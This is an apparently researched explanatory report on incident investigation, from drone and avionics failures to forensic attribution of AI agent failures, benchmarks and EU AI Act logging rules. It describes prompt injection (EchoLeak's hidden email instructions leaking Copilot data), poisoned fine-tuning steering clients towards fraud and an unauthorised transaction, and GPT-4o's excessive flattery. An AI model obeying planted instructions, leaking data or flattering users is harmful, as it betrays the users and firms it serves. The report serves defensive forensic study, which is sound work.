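| 50% | 31% | 61% | 8% |

The bottom row matters for rare failures. Nobody could make unit 4167 repeat its behaviour, so a test in which it worked normally was weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary fault. The ATSB also used evidence that did not require the failure to recur, such as the strength of the naval signal and the number of units that had no trouble.

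The top row shows that when the tests are very good, most of the remaining doubt concerns causes that nobody listed. Better tests of the listed causes can't reduce that doubt, but someone from outside the project might reduce it by adding causes to the list.

Radiation is also unusually hard to rule out, because particles are always present at cruising altitude, they leave no mark, and their effects disappear when the computer restarts. It will therefore tend to remain after investigators have eliminated other explanations, whether or not it caused the failure. Treating it as more than a remaining possibility requires positive evidence, such as a record of corrupted memory or an experiment that reproduces the same failure.

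An investigator who had ruled out faults in the delivery drone's receiver and software could similarly be tempted to blame a low-power spoofer because they had found no other explanation.

### The evidence that decided each case

| Investigation | Main explanations | Evidence that did most to decide | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ispace lander, 2023 | failed rangefinder, or software that rejected a correct reading | the altitude jump matched a cliff on the route | about two kilometres of the altitude error |
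| Ingenuity, 2024 | blade strike, or loss of visual navigation before landing | loss of tracked features in flight, then photographs of the damage | the part played by the slope; other viable scenarios |
| Flight 72, the dive | bad data combined with a weakness in the flight-control software | recorded spikes matched the dives and the 1.2-second gap in the software's protection | nothing important |
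| Flight 72, the bad data | eight possible triggers | two of three failures on one unit out of 8,000 pointed to susceptible hardware | the trigger |
| JetBlue A320, 2025 | defective computer, software flaw, particle strike, switchover | Airbus's simulator tests, which no official finding has yet confirmed | the cause |

The most helpful evidence usually came from outside the suspected part, such as a map, photographs taken afterwards, or the service history of thousands of other units. None of these cases involved an opponent trying to mislead the investigators, so they are a poor guide to how well the same methods would work against one.

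This section covers cases that are instructive and for which somebody published the reasoning. Accidents with an obvious cause would have taught less, and many unsolved ones never produce a public report. The table therefore doesn't show how often sensors, software, radiation or attackers cause failures, or how often investigators find the cause.

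## Incidents involving AI agents and the records they leave

An AI agent can fail for much the same reasons as a drone. Its tools, such as web searches, databases and payment systems, take the place of sensors and actuators, and any of them can return a wrong result. The language model can have a defect, and so can the scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. The agent can also encounter unusual conditions. An attacker can plant instructions in something the agent reads (prompt injection) or poison the model's training data.

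| Cause | Counterpart in the drone | Example in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tool output | failing receiver | a database returns last year's price |
| Defect in the model or scaffolding | bug in the estimator | a coding agent misses a bug because the scaffolding hides some error messages |
| Unusual conditions | reflected signals | a support agent gives generic advice because a request limit keeps it from looking up the order |
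| Planted instructions or poisoned data | spoofing | an email contains hidden instructions to send out private files |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe cases like the hidden error messages and the request limit.

As with the drone, the location of a disturbance doesn't reveal its origin, because planted instructions usually reach an agent through a tool. But planted instructions are easier for investigators to recover than the radio signal behind a drone's false position. A drone's log rarely contains that signal, whereas a log of everything the agent read will contain the instructions word for word. A log of the failed run won't contain poisoned training data, because the attacker planted it long before the run.

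Some cases may be impossible to resolve. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) sorts agents' failures into nine categories, including the agent, its environment and the evaluator that judged the result. If records in two source systems conflict about whether a shipment took place, an investigator can mark the case as contested instead of recording that the agent succeeded or failed.

### Factors and the records that reveal them

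Ezell and colleagues propose a framework, adapted from human-factors methods like HFACS, that sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors stay the same each time people use the agent, and include its training data, training method, scaffolding and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. For example, a coding agent that overlooks an existing function and writes a duplicate has made an error of observation. The term "cognitive error" describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a mind.

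An incident can have factors in all three groups. If a web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the page is a contextual factor, weak filtering is a system factor, and treating the page's text as an instruction is a cognitive error. This grouping suits joint causes better than a form that allows only one cause. But attacks have no group of their own. Planted instructions count as a contextual factor and poisoned training data as a system factor, so finding out how common attacks are would require counting the subcategories.

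To test these explanations, investigators need three kinds of information, which Ezell and colleagues ask developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep:

1. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffolding. They include prompts, outside text, tool calls, times, and the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts.
2. System documentation and access cover the exact version and settings, a history of changes and, in serious cases, access to the model itself.
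3. Tool information covers which tools the agent had, what it could do with them, what they returned, and their state before and after.

Change histories matter because a developer may not know which change caused the harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then became excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. A deployer without the change history could not have identified which changes to investigate.

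Ezell and colleagues also apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public accounts show that the instructions came from outside and that Copilot's safeguards stopped neither the malicious email nor the harmful output. It remains unclear from these accounts whether the model misidentified the hidden text as a request from the user, or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. Clearer marking of outside text might fix the first problem but not the second. The model's written reasoning could help investigators determine which occurred, although such reasoning does not always match what produced the action.

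### One incident, three investigators

How much an investigator can establish depends on their access to the AI system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A financial firm uses an AI assistant that runs on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

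The failure has at least five plausible causes. Somebody may have poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset. A document in the retrieval store, the collection that the assistant searches, may be corrupt. Somebody may have planted instructions in a prompt. The provider may have updated the model, or the check that authorises transactions may be weak.

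| Investigator | What it can examine | What it finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (white-box access) | the model, its training data and its settings | a link between the steering and poisoned fine-tuning examples | high |
| Financial firm (grey-box access) | prompts, logs, the retrieval store and tool calls | the suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the transaction checks ran as configured | medium |
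| Regulator (black-box access) | outputs, and whatever the others hand over | the harmful behaviour was systematic, but its cause could be in the model or in its inputs | low |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose these confidence levels for illustration, and the provider's looks too high. It relies on tracing behaviour back to particular training examples, which they describe elsewhere as often approximate and an indicator rather than proof. The provider could get stronger evidence from a counterfactual test, by repeating the fine-tuning without the suspect examples and checking whether the steering stops.

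The firm's findings also allow for joint causes. A document that has no effect by itself might still have one when combined with a poisoned model. If the checks ran as configured but an unauthorised transaction still went through, their configuration was probably part of the cause.

The provider has the best evidence and the most to lose. In this case it blamed its own training data, which makes the finding more credible. If it had cleared its model and blamed the firm's documents, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked that conclusion.

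If a provider updates a model before a regulator investigates an incident, the regulator can't tell whether the version it tests is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and dated link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieval store that produced it. There is no standard way to provide this yet.

Evidence also disappears at different speeds. Data in the processor's memory may last for less than one request. The full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, is usually lost when the request ends unless somebody has logged it. Retrieval stores last longer but keep changing. The model and its training data last longest, but they usually stay with the provider, where the firm that first notices the harm can't get them. An investigator should therefore first collect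 the evidence that will disappear soonest, even if something more durable would be better evidence.

### Re-running an agent

An agent may behave differently when an investigator reruns it, even with the right version of the model and the complete prompt, because web pages and databases may have changed since the incident. Some actions, such as a payment, are also unsafe to repeat.

The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance goes into choosing each one. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable token and so give the same answer every time. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different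 texts. The texts first diverged at the 103rd token. They differed because servers process requests in batches, and with ordinary software the size of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic for each request. Software without this dependence produced the same text all 1,000 times. Even then, an exact repeat needs the same type of processor and the same software versions.

One successful re-run is weak evidence that the agent was sound. An agent that misbehaves on 2% of runs has about a two-thirds chance of behaving well in 20 re-runs in a row (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

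Repeated runs can instead give a probability. Suppose an agent leaked a file after reading an email with planted instructions. The investigator runs the task 20 times with the email and 20 times without it, in a closed test environment. The agent leaks the file in 14 runs with the email (70%) and in one without it (5%). Out of 100 such incidents with the email, about 70 would end in a leak, and at most 5 of those would have happened anyway. So the email made the difference in at least 65 of the 70, or 93%:

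    (0.70 − 0.05) / 0.70 = 0.93

Twenty runs are too few to make that figure reliable. The true rates could plausibly be as close as 46% and 25%, which would lower the result to about 45%. The calculation also assumes that the test environment matches the original conditions, and more runs wouldn't correct a mismatch.

### Which step made the difference

An agent may take dozens of steps, and investigators often want to know which one mattered. They can redo one step, let the agent continue and compare the outcomes. Mahale shows that the answer depends on what happens to the later steps, which can follow one of three rules:

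- With fresh randomness, the later steps run again and make new random choices.
- With the same randomness, the later steps run again but reuse the random numbers from the original run.
- With later steps fixed, they keep their original actions, so only the direct effect of the changed step remains.

Mahale's test case is an artificial agent with four steps. The first and third have no influence on the outcome. The second retrieves a value that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The fourth is a tool call that returns the same value nine times out of ten and the opposite value otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two values. In the original run both were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows the average change in the outcome when the investigator redoes one step.

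| Step redone | Fresh randomness | Same randomness | Later steps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant first step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Irrelevant third step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers, the irrelevant first step appears to matter as much as the retrieval, because redoing that step also reruns the retrieval, which then comes out as 0 half the time. Reusing the original random numbers removes this false effect. Holding the later steps fixed shows that half of the retrieval's effect was direct and half went through the tool call.

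Reusing random numbers can still mislead. In the one run in ten where the tool call reverses the value, the retrieval's effects along two paths cancel exactly, so the measured effect is zero even though the retrieval influenced the outcome. Exact cancellation requires the two paths to have equal weight, which may be rare in practice, but an investigator with only one run shouldn't treat a zero as proof that a step was harmless.

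Mahale also compared this approach with an existing rule that identifies the cause as the latest step with a clear effect. That rule picked the tool call in all 60 runs, but when the randomness was kept the same, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible, because the difference came from the retrieval but the outcome only became inevitable at the tool call. An investigator who reports one of these steps needs to say whether it is where the difference arose or where the outcome became inevitable.

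Nobody has tried these estimators on a real agent. Mahale planned an experiment on a working system but had no suitable one. Reusing randomness is also harder with a real language model, because changing one step changes the probabilities of every later token. If 18% of the probability has moved to other tokens, the best possible method chooses the same token 82% of the time. Reusing the random number chose the same token 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but only 0.4% of the time with 100,000, which is closer to a real model's vocabulary.

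### Tests of automatic attribution

Reading a long log by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to find the decisive step. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published the first benchmark for this, Who&When, in 2025. *FALAT* (2026) describes it as 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each run, people labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step.

Early methods had a model read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or search it by repeated halving. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what it affected. Without re-running anything, it judges which step, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked one film in it,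 and the final answer was five films instead of six. *DeFA* identified the second agent's step as the cause, which matched the human label.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when every method used the same model, GLM-5.2. Who&When Pro is a newer and larger benchmark. Deng and colleagues took 300 runs from it and measured the accuracy for agents on only 89 of them.

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Pro: agent | Pro: step |
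|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Best of the other methods | 63.6 | 43.5 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

DeFA had the highest score in every column, but other papers from 2026 use different runs and scoring rules, so these figures don't show that it had the best result of the year. On Who&When, its lead over the simplest method also narrows to 3.2 points (71.7% against 68.5%) if an answer within three steps of the label counts as correct. The simplest method may be good enough for an investigator who would read the neighbouring steps anyway.

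The diagnoses seem useful. When Deng and colleagues fed them into a system that learns from an agent's past runs, its accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points.

Even the simplest method finds about 70% of the decisive steps in Who&When Pro, compared with 18% in Who&When. One reason is how researchers built the newer benchmark. According to *ReCast* (2026), they took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed. The true cause is therefore known, but the insertion can leave traces that show where it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in runs of one agent, ALFAgent, no written reasoning follows the inserted error, so a program that always picks the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. *BLADE* (2026) removed benchmark data that revealed where the errors were. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out runs by single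 agents and describes attribution on them as nearly saturated.

Natural failures are also harder to trace because they may have no single decisive step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that failures in complex tasks often arise from several errors that build on one another, so it counts a step as contributing even if correcting that step alone would not have saved the task.

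These tests mostly measure how well a method locates an error. DeFA named the right type of error in only 41% of the Pro runs. The benchmark's 18 error types are grouped into perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination, with no group for attacks. A method could therefore find exactly where an agent began to follow a planted instruction and still classify the failure as a reasoning error.

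### Missing inputs and several right answers

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records and then removed parts of the records.

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
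|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's description and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher throughout. But no model can read a planted instruction that is missing from the log, so missing inputs should still reduce accuracy. Letting the method re-run parts of the task raised its accuracy for steps only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

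Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. Before any discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed with an alpha of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. Benchmarks also define the decisive step differently, so the same answer can be correct on one and wrong on another. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, Deng and colleagues blame the invention, because they look for the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues blame the failed check, because the task was still recoverable until then.

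*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several valid attributions. Three experts independently labelled 289 runs and differed on the decisive step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. The researchers keep all the labels and rank steps by how many experts chose them, so that developers can start with the steps that everyone considers wrong. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions another method, which returns a region of the log with a calibrated chance of containing the error. An investigator can see from the size of the region how much is still unknown, which a single step would not show.

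### Logging duties in European law

The EU's AI Act sets logging and incident-reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Most of the logging rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I |
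| 19 | the provider must keep the logs for at least six months | same dates as Article 12 |
| 26 | the deployer must keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents | same dates as Article 12 |
| 73 | the provider must report serious incidents and investigate them | 2 August 2026 |

Article 73 also forbids a provider from altering the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Mahale points out that providers therefore already have a duty to investigate, although nobody is yet required to keep the logs an investigation would need. A provider might dispute even the duty to investigate by arguing that it has no high-risk system yet, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among the postponed ones.

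Many existing agents may be exempt from the logging rules. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act also lets providers decide whether to record much of the information needed for attribution. In Mahale's reading, Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data. For all the other uses in Annex III, the log must serve general purposes such as monitoring risks. A provider could meet that requirement without recording which retrieval or tool call determined a decision. The European Commission has asked standards bodies to specify the logs, but its request only refers them back to Article 12. A draft standard on logging, which was open for comment until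 August 2026, may fill the gap.

Providers must keep a system's technical description for ten years but its logs for only six months. They have to keep only the logs they control, so when an agent uses services from several companies, nobody has to keep the whole record.

### Robots, drones and automated vehicles

These articles mostly do not apply directly to robots, drones and cars. The Act leaves vehicles and aircraft to the laws for those sectors, and the European Union has now done the same for machinery, which includes many robots. The Commission must write equivalent requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, including rules on logs and serious incidents, to apply by 2 August 2028.

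UN Regulation No. 157, an international standard for automated lane-keeping, requires cars with such a system to have a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry includes the time and, where relevant, the reason. Event data recorders, which many ordinary cars also have, store a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a collision.

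Investigators can usually tell from these records whether the driver or the system was in control, which matters for liability. The records are much less useful for finding a cause inside the system. If a car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, an investigator would need the camera images and the software's list of detected objects to tell whether the cause was a dirty camera, a software bug or a projected image. These rules don't require a recorder to keep the images or the list.

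### The cost of a fuller record

Mahale lists twelve requirements for a record that would support causal attribution. The table gives the ones that add most to an ordinary log.

| Record | What it makes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps, and which earlier output each one used | reconstructing the run | small |
| Full input and output of every step | finding a planted instruction or a wrong tool result | grows with use, and includes private data |
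| Outside data that each tool read, and when | re-running against the same conditions | grows with use |
| Key behind each random choice | re-running with the same randomness | free at the design stage, impossible to add later |
| Versions of the model, software and processor | telling a change in the agent from a change in the server | small |
| Probabilities of the tokens the model could have chosen | more precise estimates of a step's effect | large |
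| Identifier shared by all the companies involved | joining partial logs | needs agreement between companies |

A run of 50,000 tokens takes up about 200 kilobytes as text, but storing the probability of every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 at each step, at two bytes each, would take 10 gigabytes. Mahale expects this requirement to be the first that companies negotiate away, which seems reasonable, since attribution without it is less precise but still possible. The key for random choices is more useful for the storage it needs, provided that developers include it from the start.

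Privacy is harder to deal with, because the inputs that reveal a planted instruction may also contain people's letters, accounts and medical questions. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing only redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators the full logs on request. They also suggest that developers store complete logs for a default period, extend it if an incident needs investigation, and keep logs longer where agents handle money or other sensitive matters. In 2025 Anthropic's default was 30 days, with up to two years for detected violations of its policies. If the financial firm had noticed the steering after seven weeks, a 30-day limit would already have erased the logs from nearly all of the first three weeks.

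Some customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that such agreements may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest strict conditions for them. Customers probably want these agreements because their data is sensitive, so the missing logs may be the ones investigators need most after a leak.

Developers could protect trade secrets by letting investigators examine a model on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to the systems it supervises and order companies to retain data, and companies can negotiate what others see of their business secrets. But an order to retain data can't bring back logs that a company has already deleted.

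Using language models to read the logs raises the same concerns. A firm that sends its logs to a model run by another company discloses them to that company. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on using language models to analyze logs, and lists privacy, cost, limits on how much text a model can take in, and invented findings among the risks.

Mahale would keep the execution record for ten years, the same period as the technical documentation, but has not analysed whether EU data-protection law would allow that. One compromise is to keep small items, such as versions, step order and random keys, for ten years and the text for a shorter time. The company could also store a cryptographic hash of the text, a short code computed from it that would be different if the text were altered. If a customer or another company still had a copy of the text, an investigator could use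 the hash to check that it was genuine. If nobody had a copy, the investigator would know which steps the agent took but not what it had read.
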